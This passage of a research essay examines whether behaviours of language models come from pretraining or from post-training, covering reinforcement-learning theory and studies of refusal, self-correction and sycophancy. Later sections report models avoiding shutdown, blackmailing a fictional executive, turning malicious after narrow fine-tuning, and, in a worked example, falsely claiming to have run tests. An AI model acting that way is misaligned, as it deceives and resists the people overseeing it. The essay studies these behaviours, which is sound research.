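The objection therefore weakens the training threshold only for starting rates below it. Direct amplification is still plausible when the starting rate is above the threshold. A lower rate doesn't show that training couldn't reach the behavior, but it does mean something raised the rate along the way, which "the base model already did it" leaves out. Measuring the rate at each saved checkpoint would show whether it rose before or after the first rewarded success.

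### The cost of finding a rare response

Theory supports a link between the base model's rate and the amount of sampling that training needs. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define a coverage coefficient, which is different from coverage in the sense of the share of problems solved:

C = the largest value, over all prompts x and responses y, of π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x).

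Here π_ref is the model before reinforcement learning, and π* is the best model that training could produce under a penalty for moving away from π_ref. C is roughly the number of responses someone must draw from π_ref to get a good one by chance. If π* nearly always gives one response that π_ref gives once in 1,024 samples, C is about 1,024.

The paper's main lower bound uses a model in which one hidden response earns a high reward. Unless an algorithm in the paper's framework tests at least an eighth of all possible responses, it must either draw about C responses from the starting model or search through parameter settings until it finds one that favors the hidden response. The number of attempts that search takes grows exponentially with the number of features. The number of samples drawn from the starting model doubles with every extra bit of selection, so 10 bits take about a thousand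 samples and 30 bits take about a billion.

The theorem describes the worst case for a simplified class of models, similar to a network in which training adjusts only the last layer. Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, must draw more samples as C grows, but the number of reward checks it needs doesn't depend on C because it sends only informative responses to the checker.

They also show that, under stronger assumptions, step-by-step exploration can avoid much of the sampling. Suppose a solution needs five steps, and a model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will get all five right once in 100,000 samples, or 16.6 bits. If a checker could confirm each step and the model could restart from the last correct one, it would need about 10 attempts per step, or 50 in total. A method that rewards steps can therefore easily reach solutions whose rate is far below the training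 threshold for ordinary RLVR.

In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) use a similar measure that depends on a sampling budget, N. They measure how often a response drawn from a target distribution is at least N times rarer under the model than under the target. If the target gives a solution one time in 10 and the model gives it one time in 5,000, the ratio is 500, so the solution counts as missing at N = 100 and covered at N = 1,000. They prove that a low share of missing responses is necessary and sufficient for a method that draws about N responses and keeps the best to succeed. For GRPO, they say only that some form of this condition is thought to be necessary.

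### Accessible support

Li and Liu distinguish eliciting abilities from creating them using what they call accessible support, the set of behaviors a model can practically produce on a finite budget. The budget limits sampling, search, and how far training may move the model. Post-training elicits an ability if it makes a behavior already in this set more reliable, and creates one if it adds a new behavior to the set.

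They describe four situations. In the first, the base model already shows the behavior in ordinary sampling. In the second, the behavior appears only in the tail, when someone draws many samples. In the third, a barrier blocks it, as when a long solution depends on a series of improbable steps that ordinary sampling rarely completes. In the fourth, the behavior has zero probability, and training needs new outside information. An untruncated softmax model has almost no true zeros, so in practice the fourth situation has to mean a rate too low to matter.

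For behaviors in the tail, they give a formula for when reinforcement learning makes a rare response overtake a common one. If a penalty of strength β holds the model near its starting point, the best trained model satisfies

ln(q_a / q_b) = ln(p_a / p_b) + (R_a − R_b) / β,

where p_a and p_b are the starting probabilities of responses a and b, q_a and q_b are their probabilities after training, and R_a and R_b are their rewards. Suppose a behavior with a rate of 1 in 1,024 earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. At β = 0.5 its new rate is 0.7%, at β = 0.2 it is 13%, and at β = 0.1 it is 96%. A sudden jump in a benchmark score can therefore come from a smooth reweighting of something the model already did. The formula gives the optimum, though, and a run that never samples the behavior won't reach it. Yue and colleagues removed the penalty from their main comparison of algorithms,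 so finding the behavior was probably the tighter limit there.

Accessible support is a useful idea, but Li and Liu call it a diagnostic concept without a unique estimator. A behavior can move from "unreachable" to "in the tail" when someone draws more samples. The training threshold leaves less room to choose how many samples to draw, because the number of responses in the run sets the budget.

Yang provides evidence about the barrier case from 57 problems that the starting models never got right but often left unfinished. For 56 of them, the step that decided the trained model's solution also appeared in the starting model's samples. The starting model had the pieces but lacked a completed solution. In a separate random sample, nine of the ten new steps that a human reader upheld also appeared in the starting model's samples.

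Finding a step somewhere in many samples shows little more than that the model can produce it, so this result also needs a control. Yang ran one on physics problems by searching the trained model's samples for steps that only the starting model seemed to have. This search succeeded about as often as the original one. The overlap therefore suggests that the two models have similar repertoires, but it is weak evidence that either can do everything the other can.

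### Probing what training can reach

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) directly measures how models respond to training. It defines a model's reachability as the highest expected score the model can attain with a given set of training methods and a fixed budget. Two checkpoints of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers, the best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5%, and the best run from the other reached 55%.

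This is a difficulty for any threshold based only on the starting score. If every problem had a per-sample success rate of 3.5%, about a quarter of groups of eight samples would contain a success, so both checkpoints would have had plenty to learn from. But the team measured starting accuracy with greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step. Two models with the same greedy score can have quite different success rates when sampled. Comparing their pass@k curves would show whether that explains the gap.

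Mao and colleagues also gave rewards by coip flip to find out what a model can reach without being told which answers are right. They prove that such rewards carry no information about correctness. An early checkpoint, after 34 billion tokens of pretraining, gained about half a point on average with either correct or random rewards. A late checkpoint, after 3,896 billion tokens, gained 79.5 points with correct rewards and 4.3 with random ones. Five billion tokens into the next stage, which used more task-focused text, random rewards alone added 26.8 points on average to a starting score of 13.5%.

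In another experiment, the late-pretraining checkpoint and the next-stage checkpoint trained on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. When the late-pretraining checkpoint had written the responses, it gained 0.6 points on average and the next-stage checkpoint gained 4.5. When the next-stage checkpoint had written them, the late-pretraining checkpoint gained 2.9 points and the next-stage checkpoint gained 13.7. Both checkpoints trained on the same successes, so chance differences in which successes each one saw can't explain why their gains differed.

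The random-reward result is unstable. Across twelve checkpoints from the later stage, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, with gains above 10 points at only three. The largest average gain came from four of eight runs. Choosing the best run afterward also uses the correct answers, so the averages are better evidence than the maximums. The gains may partly come from general habits of answering. Random rewards raised one checkpoint from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% even when random tokens replaced the questions, as long as the prompt kept its instruction to solve a math problem. Without that instruction, scores stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that training may simply teach a more reliable way of decoding.

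The probe complements the two thresholds for attribution. A researcher can train the base model and a control with the same method and budget, then compare the gains. The early OLMo-2 checkpoint is a better control for this than a guesser because it has the same design as the base model and has already learned some English.

### When samples become noise

People discussing the paper by Yue and colleagues online have also argued for a cutoff by distinguishing a network from the algorithm it has learned. A network trained as a calculator still gives "duck" a tiny probability after "2 + 2 =", but the calculator algorithm would never output "duck", so that token is noise if it is sampled. According to this argument, raising k at first yields unlikely results of what a model has learned. Beyond some value of k, the only new hits are random text that happens to pass the check, which would not be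 evidence of ability.

Reinforcement learning makes a rewarded response more likely even if the model first produced it by chance. The next samples come from the changed model, so many rounds of this could take a model well beyond its original algorithm. But training can only reinforce a response that has been sampled, and a run of 460,800 responses is very unlikely to include a given response with a probability of 10^-30.

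The argument includes no value for k, and there may be no sharp boundary. One possible way to avoid needing one is to compare the probability the model assigns to a correct solution after its own problem with the probability it assigns to the same solution after a different problem. A model assigns a probability to any text, so we can do this without waiting for it to write the solution. "Duck" is about as improbable after "2 + 3 =" as after "2 + 2 =", so the difference is close to zero bits. If a solution is 40 bits more probable after its own problem, the model is responding to the problem, even if the solution's probability is only 10^-30.

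Some of those 40 bits may come from copying, because a solution repeats numbers and names from its problem. A stricter control is a wrong solution of the same length that uses the same numbers and departs from the correct one at the deciding step. If the model assigns the correct version a higher probability across many such pairs, it has learned something about which step is right. The check can still miss an ability the model would express in different words, because it scores only the solutions the researcher wrote down.

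## Judge claims about refusal, self-correction and misconduct

The claim that pretraining already supplied a behavior also comes up when people discuss whether assistants refuse harmful requests, fix their own mistakes, flatter users or resist being shut down. These behaviors are in some ways harder to measure than mathematical ability. There is usually no answer key, so researchers count stock phrases or ask an AI judge, and many tests offer only two options. But the behaviors are often common enough to measure with one response per prompt, so the main difficulty is inferring a behavior's origin from its rate.

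### Refusal in base models

Base models sometimes refuse harmful requests, although researchers commonly assumed that models learn to refuse only in post-training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench to three base models: Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (9 billion) and LLaMA 1 (7 billion). They formatted each request as a user-assistant dialogue and took one response by greedy decoding. They counted a response as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests, and the chat models built on them refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests.

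This supports a rate claim, and the harmless requests are a good control, because a model that apologized at random would refuse harmful and harmless requests equally often. But the 48% is the share of requests the model refused under greedy decoding, which gives one response per request. It can't show whether the model would refuse a given request in 10% of random samples or in 90%.

The opening phrase of a refusal also doesn't show why the model refused. In some refusals, the stated reason is that the model doesn't understand the request or can't do it, which Kissane and colleagues call an "incompetent refusal". A test of whether pretraining taught a model to object to harm should count these separately.

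To find out whether base and chat models refuse in the same way, researchers compared their activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it reads. They averaged the activations over 32 harmful requests and over 32 harmless ones, then took the difference to get a "refusal direction". Removing this direction from the Qwen and Gemma base models nearly eliminated their refusals, and a direction taken from the chat model worked on its base model too. These results suggest that post-training strengthened a mechanism the base model already had, which couldn't be inferred from refusal rates alone. In the LLaMA 1 base model, however, removing the direction didn't stop the refusals.

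*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tested the reverse transfer and found that a refusal direction from a base model had limited effect on the post-trained model. Its tests included the same Qwen and Gemma models. Post-training therefore seems to have kept part of the base model's refusal mechanism and changed the rest.

Finding the refusal direction in a base model is weaker evidence than finding refusals. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that harmful requests activate the direction in base models much as they do in chat models, but that base models don't refuse them. A model may need to recognize harmful content just to predict news articles and forum threads, whether or not it would ever refuse.

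### Self-correction and the word "wait"

Reports on reasoning models describe "aha moments" during reinforcement learning, when a model stops, notices an error and fixes it. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from the company Essential AI, looked for this ability in 40 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. It used six datasets covering mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge. Each prompt contained a problem and a flawed solution, followed by the word "Wait,". The flawed solution came from another model in one version of the test and from the checkpoint's own failed attempt in the other. Any right answer counted as reflection, even if the response never mentioned an error.

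The 40 checkpoints and six datasets gave 240 combinations. The models corrected at least one of another model's solutions in 231 of them, and at least one of their own in 154. These are existence claims, so they depend heavily on the size of the dataset. One set of another model's flawed solutions has 8,223 items, so a checkpoint that corrected one in 1,000 would almost certainly correct at least one. The matching set of the 7-billion-parameter model's own mistakes has 113 items, and a checkpoint with the same success rate would correct at least one only 11% of the time. The paper also describes 154 out of 240 as self-correction in 64.2% of "task attempts". This figure is the share of combinations with at least one success, but it is easy to misread as a success rate.

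The paper's evidence on rates is more useful. On the 8,223-item set, accuracy rose steadily with pretraining, and its correlation with the logarithm of computing power was 0.84. The correlation was only 0.32 when the models had to correct their own mistakes on the same type of problem, but it was 0.75 for how often they explicitly pointed out an error. More pretraining was therefore linked more closely to pointing out errors than to correcting them.

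The experimenters wrote the "Wait,", so they also tested prompts without it and prompts with "Wait, I made a mistake". The models corrected some errors without any cue, and more when the prompt admitted a mistake. With "Wait," alone, accuracy fitted the formula

accuracy = e·B + (1 − e)·A,

where e is the share of responses that explicitly point out an error, B is the accuracy after the admission and A is the accuracy with no cue. If e is 40%, B is 50% and A is 10%, for example, accuracy is 26%. These results support the claim that pretraining teaches a model to repair flawed reasoning when something prompts it to look again. They don't show how often a base model would stop to check its work unprompted.

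*From Emergence to Control* (2025) found that a pretrained model reflected on its own work in about 0.6% of cases on MATH500. If the model gave one response to each of the 500 problems, it reflected in three of them, and the 95% interval runs from 0.1% to 1.7%.

In *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched a much larger set of responses, 40,000 from each of several base models. They sampled eight responses to each of 500 mathematics questions at each of ten temperatures, with top-p 0.9. They counted responses containing phrases such as "recheck" or "let's try again", but excluded "wait" because it often appeared without any reflection. The Qwen2.5 models produced the most such responses, and Llama-3.1-8B produced none. By the 3/n rule, Llama's average rate under those settings was below about 1 in 13,000, though the model may have used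 other words when checking its work.

Liu and colleagues then read responses from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and found four kinds of reflection. Some confirmed a right answer, some corrected a wrong one, some replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and some repeated themselves without reaching an answer. Only the second kind is self-correction, but a count of reflection phrases includes all four. In a smaller Qwen model, most of the reflection phrases appeared in responses with wrong final answers. That doesn't prove the reflections were useless, since a model may reflect more on problems it was going to get wrong anyway. A better test would cut each response off just before the reflection, sample continuations with and without it, and compare their accuracy.

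Post-trained models can also reflect without correcting an error. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, used reinforcement learning on the base model Qwen2.5-32B and often saw what it calls an "Oops Moment", in which the model reaches the right answer, then reflects and changes it to a wrong one. *First Try Matters* (2025) fine-tuned two instruction-tuned models on five sets of worked solutions. In some of the solutions the reflection fixed an error, and in others it only confirmed an answer that was already right. Raising the share of solutions with corrections from 0% to 100% gave no extra benefit. A higher rate of reflection after training therefore doesn't by itself show that training amplified self-correction.

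### Sycophancy and the missing control

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A common explanation blames training on human preferences, because people often prefer responses that agree with them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this by running three benchmarks on models whose developers had released a checkpoint from every stage of training. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user argues against it. The Perez benchmark gives the user's views and asks the model to choose between two opinions, so 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT measures how often a model validates the user or avoids criticism when giving personal advice. AI judges scored the responses, and the table gives the percentage they found sycophantic:

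| Benchmark | Model | Base | After fine-tuning on examples | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
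| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause, since the fine-tuned checkpoints already had at least 85% of the final models' scores. On the Perez benchmark, however, those scores include chance agreement. OLMo 3 scored 29.6 points above neutral after fine-tuning and 43.5 points above at the end, so only 68% of its final tilt toward the user was present after fine-tuning. Most of the rest came from the last stage, RLVR, so the corrected figure still doesn't point to preference training as the main cause. By the same calculation, about half of the final tilt in all three model families was already present in the base models.

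The base models' SycEval scores are harder to interpret, because the benchmark doesn't measure how often a model would change its answer without pressure. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) includes that control. Huang and Cai used 240 short moral accounts and wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves. The user then either stated the opposite opinion or made a neutral remark about having looked at the question again. In OLMo 3 7B, at the end of the first stage of pretraining, the average probability of reversing the verdict was 0.46 after the neutral remark and 0.24 higher after the opposing opinion. A raw count would have shown a rate of about 70%, most of which had nothing to do with pleasing the user.

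Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, used a different control. They tested 13 checkpoints from five model families on multiple-choice questions and read the probabilities of the answer letters directly instead of waiting for rare samples. When the prompt said that a professor had chosen a wrong answer, every base model shifted toward that answer. A sentence that only said the letter was one of the options produced between half and all of the same effect. Much of what looks like deference to an expert is therefore the model repeating a letter it has just read.

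They also separated a suggestion's influence from the model's confidence. A model's lead is the log-probability of its own answer minus that of the answer the user suggests, and the push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. The model switches only if the push is at least as large as the lead. If the push is 3, a model with a lead of 2 can switch and a model with a lead of 6 won't, though the suggestion influenced both equally. Post-training made the typical lead two to twenty times as large, so a post-trained model can switch less often even if suggestions influence it just as much.

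The base models Yao and colleagues could measure mostly kept their correct answers when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Most released models gave up more than half of their correct answers on the questions where they were least confident. The high SycEval scores of base models do not necessarily contradict the base-model result, because SycEval's rebuttals included arguments and citations, and it had no neutral control. Sycophancy covers several behaviors, so anyone making a claim about its origin has to specify which one.

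### Shutdown and blackmail scenarios

There is less evidence about base models and serious misconduct. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) reports that, in questionnaires by Perez and colleagues, models with more reinforcement learning from human feedback stated a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. That suggests post-training contributed. In the paper's own test, the model chooses between "KEEP" and "STOP" in invented shutdown scenarios, so choosing at random would produce "KEEP" half the time. The paper also warns that choosing "KEEP" doesn't show that the model has a goal of preserving itself.

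Open-ended scenarios avoid that problem, but their results can depend heavily on what the experimenter writes in the prompt. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* tested models in a scenario where they could blackmail a fictional executive who planned to shut them down. Adding three lines to the system prompt, which allowed the model to use personal information to reach its goals, raised the blackmail rate from 18% to 68% for Ministral 8B and from 28% to 61% for Gemma 3 12B. Both models had been through post-training, so the experiment does not provide direct evidence about pretraining.

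### Why a high base rate does not settle the origin

A behavior that is common in a base model may not have come from ordinary web text, because pretraining data can also include chatbot transcripts or even instruction data. Commenters on *Base LLMs refuse too* pointed out that Qwen2's developers had put instruction data into pretraining and that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's. According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), OLMo 3's training before the final base model also included instruction data and written reasoning. Huang and Cai found that within 2,000 steps of adding such data to OLMo 3 7B's training, the increase in reversals caused by an opposing opinion went from 0.24 to 0.59. The finished base model scored 0.54, so anyone who tested only that model might have attributed the habit to web text, when most of it appeared after the instruction data was added.

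LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests even though the web text it was trained on predates ChatGPT's release, so chatbot transcripts are not necessary for refusals. But its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. Kissane and colleagues think post-training may have added new ways of refusing for this model.

Post-training can also change which questions trigger a behavior while leaving its average rate nearly unchanged. Huang and Cai followed 29 training lineages from a base model to a released one, some of them sharing a base. The effect of an opposing opinion typically rose or fell by only 0.11 between the two. They then tried to predict which questions each final model would give way on. After accounting for how models answered without pressure, they measured how much of the remaining prediction error each earlier checkpoint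 removed. In six final models that shared a base with other models, the base removed at most 15%, while the model's own checkpoint after preference training removed 85% to 98%. A model trained differently from the same base removed at most 44%.

So a base model and its assistant can both give in to pressure half the time, but on different questions. Five models were an exception. They were trained by reinforcement learning directly from the OLMo 3 7B base, with no fine-tuning on examples in between, and the base removed between 33% and 94% of the error on a version of the measure that combined several kinds of pressure. This fits the view that reinforcement learning on its own mostly reweights what the base model does, while fine-tuning on examples can replace it.

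### Why a low base rate does not exclude pretraining

The discussion under *Base LLMs refuse too* also includes a commenter's test of Pythia 12B, a base model trained on an older, public collection of text. With a plain "User" and "Assistant" layout, it refused 13% of harmful requests. With Vicuna's system prompt, which describes an assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers, it refused 100%. The system prompt contains nothing about refusing, so the model must have learned from its pretraining text that this kind of character refuses harmful requests, or at least that it often refuses requests. Many of these refusals were incompetent, and the commenter reported no tests of harmless requests with the system prompt, so the result doesn't rule out a model that would refuse everything.

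This makes it hard to say whether a prompt supplies a behavior or reveals one. A prompt that spells out the behavior, like the extra lines in the blackmail scenario, supplies much of it, while one that only describes the situation supplies less. Researchers can check how much a prompt supplies by giving it to a control model or by using it with requests that shouldn't trigger the behavior.

A little training can also change a rate sharply. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) studied models that began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behavior. So few examples could hardly have taught good behavior from scratch, so a low rate of it just before this second fine-tuning would have been a poor guide to what the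 models had already learned. They may have learned it in earlier post-training, though, so the result alone isn't evidence that it came from pretraining.

Reinforcement learning can also start from a low rate. At 0.6% per response, spontaneous reflection would appear about six times in each step of the training run by Yue and colleagues, which drew 1,024 responses per step. That makes amplification plausible, provided that reflection leads to more right answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) similarly proves that sycophancy increases when sycophantic responses are overrepresented among the starting model's high-reward responses. If 10% of all responses are sycophantic but 20% of the best-rated ones are, preference training will push the rate up. The result therefore depends on which responses earn high rewards as well as on the starting rate.

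### Changing the pretraining text

The most direct way to find out whether pretraining text causes a behavior is to change the text and train the model again. Tice and colleagues did this with four versions of their model. Besides the ordinary model and the one with added documents about well-behaved AIs, they trained a model on text from which they had filtered most discussion of AI, and another with added documents about misbehaving AIs. The added documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the test questions. Another 1,503 questions had no matching documents. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training:

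| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The filtered model is the most relevant to claims about where the ordinary model's conduct came from. Removing the AI text lowered the rate by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other, so this text probably caused part of the behavior. Adding good examples had a larger effect, which carried over to the held-out questions. Adding bad examples had no effect on the held-out questions. Each version was trained only once, and the reported error bars cover only changes in the wording and order of the prompt, so a difference of six points could be chance.

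After identical post-training, the model pretrained with documents about misbehaving AIs made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model, although it had made more before post-training on the questions with matching documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct a behavior more easily when pretraining included clear examples of it.

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added reflections on safety to pretraining text. The share of attacks that succeeded against the base model fell from 9.89% to 2.92% with one version of the method and to 1.01% with another. This reduction appeared before any fine-tuning, so post-training can't have caused it.

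In one unusual setting, pretraining was necessary for self-correction. *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models* (2025) trained models to read out the sequence of a peptide, a short chain of amino acids, and gave them a special "reflection" token for marking errors. Models pretrained with the token used it and became more accurate, while models that saw it only in fine-tuning never used it. Even so, one pretrained model kept its original answer after 67.8% of its reflection tokens, so producing the token did not always mean correcting an error.

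Tracing a behavior back to particular documents takes less computation than retraining but is less conclusive. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found internal features that control malicious behavior in fine-tuned models. They searched a million web documents for text that activates those features and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on those documents didn't reliably make them misbehave, but fine-tuning on instructions and responses derived from the same content did. The stories may have taught the models what villains are like without making the models act like them.

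### An illustration with invented figures

Suppose a coding assistant often claims to have run tests when it hasn't, and its developer says, "The base model would eventually do that too, so it comes from pretraining."

Researchers write 200 coding tasks in which the model has no way to run tests. They sample 50 responses to each from the base model, at temperature 1 and without truncation. Those settings give every possible response some chance of appearing, so the developer's claim that the base model would "eventually" say it had run the tests would also be true of an untrained network. The researchers therefore measure how often the base model says this. They also leave the answers open-ended, because random guessing on a yes/no question about the tests would produce a false "yes" half the time.

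They repeat the sampling with a second base model, pretrained on the same text minus all logs of coding assistants at work. Then they give both models the same post-training:

| | Ordinary base model | Base model without the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Responses containing "all tests pass" | 300 | 150 |
| False reports, after reading every match | 120 (1.2%) | 20 (0.2%) |
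| Rate of false reports after post-training | 24% | 21% |

Counting every match for the phrase would have given the ordinary base model a rate of 3%, but 180 of its 300 matches are harmless, such as a plan to release the code once all tests pass. The researchers also read a random sample of the responses without the phrase, to check that the search hadn't missed many false reports worded differently.

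Of the 120 false reports, 90 came from ten tasks with nine each and 30 came from tasks with one each, while the other 160 tasks produced none. Treating all 10,000 responses as independent gives a 95% interval of 1.0% to 1.4% for the false-report rate. Allowing for differences between tasks widens it to about 0.7% to 1.7%. The base model made at least one false report on 20% of the tasks, but it didn't reach a minimum rate of 20% on any of them. These results support the claim that the base model sometimes makes false reports, but not that it tends to make them.

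The logs made false reports six times as common in the base model, which is 2.6 bits, and 6.4 bits of selection remained. The reinforcement learning run drew 51,200 responses to similar tasks. At the starting rates, these would include about 614 false reports from the ordinary model and 102 from the other model, plenty to reinforce in either case. That may be why the final rates are so close. With one training run each, the three-point gap could also be chance.

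The ordinary base model's rate of false reports also depends on the prompt. It rises from 1.2% to 9% when the prompt includes a truthful test report from an earlier task, probably because the model copies the pattern.

Finally, they repeat the post-training of the ordinary model with a reward that checks whether the tests were really run. The rate of false reports falls from 24% of responses to 2%. The developer was right that the base model already made false reports, and the logs account for most of those. But the assistant makes them so often mainly because the original reward didn't distinguish false reports from true ones. The developer should therefore fix the reward before paying for another pretraining run.
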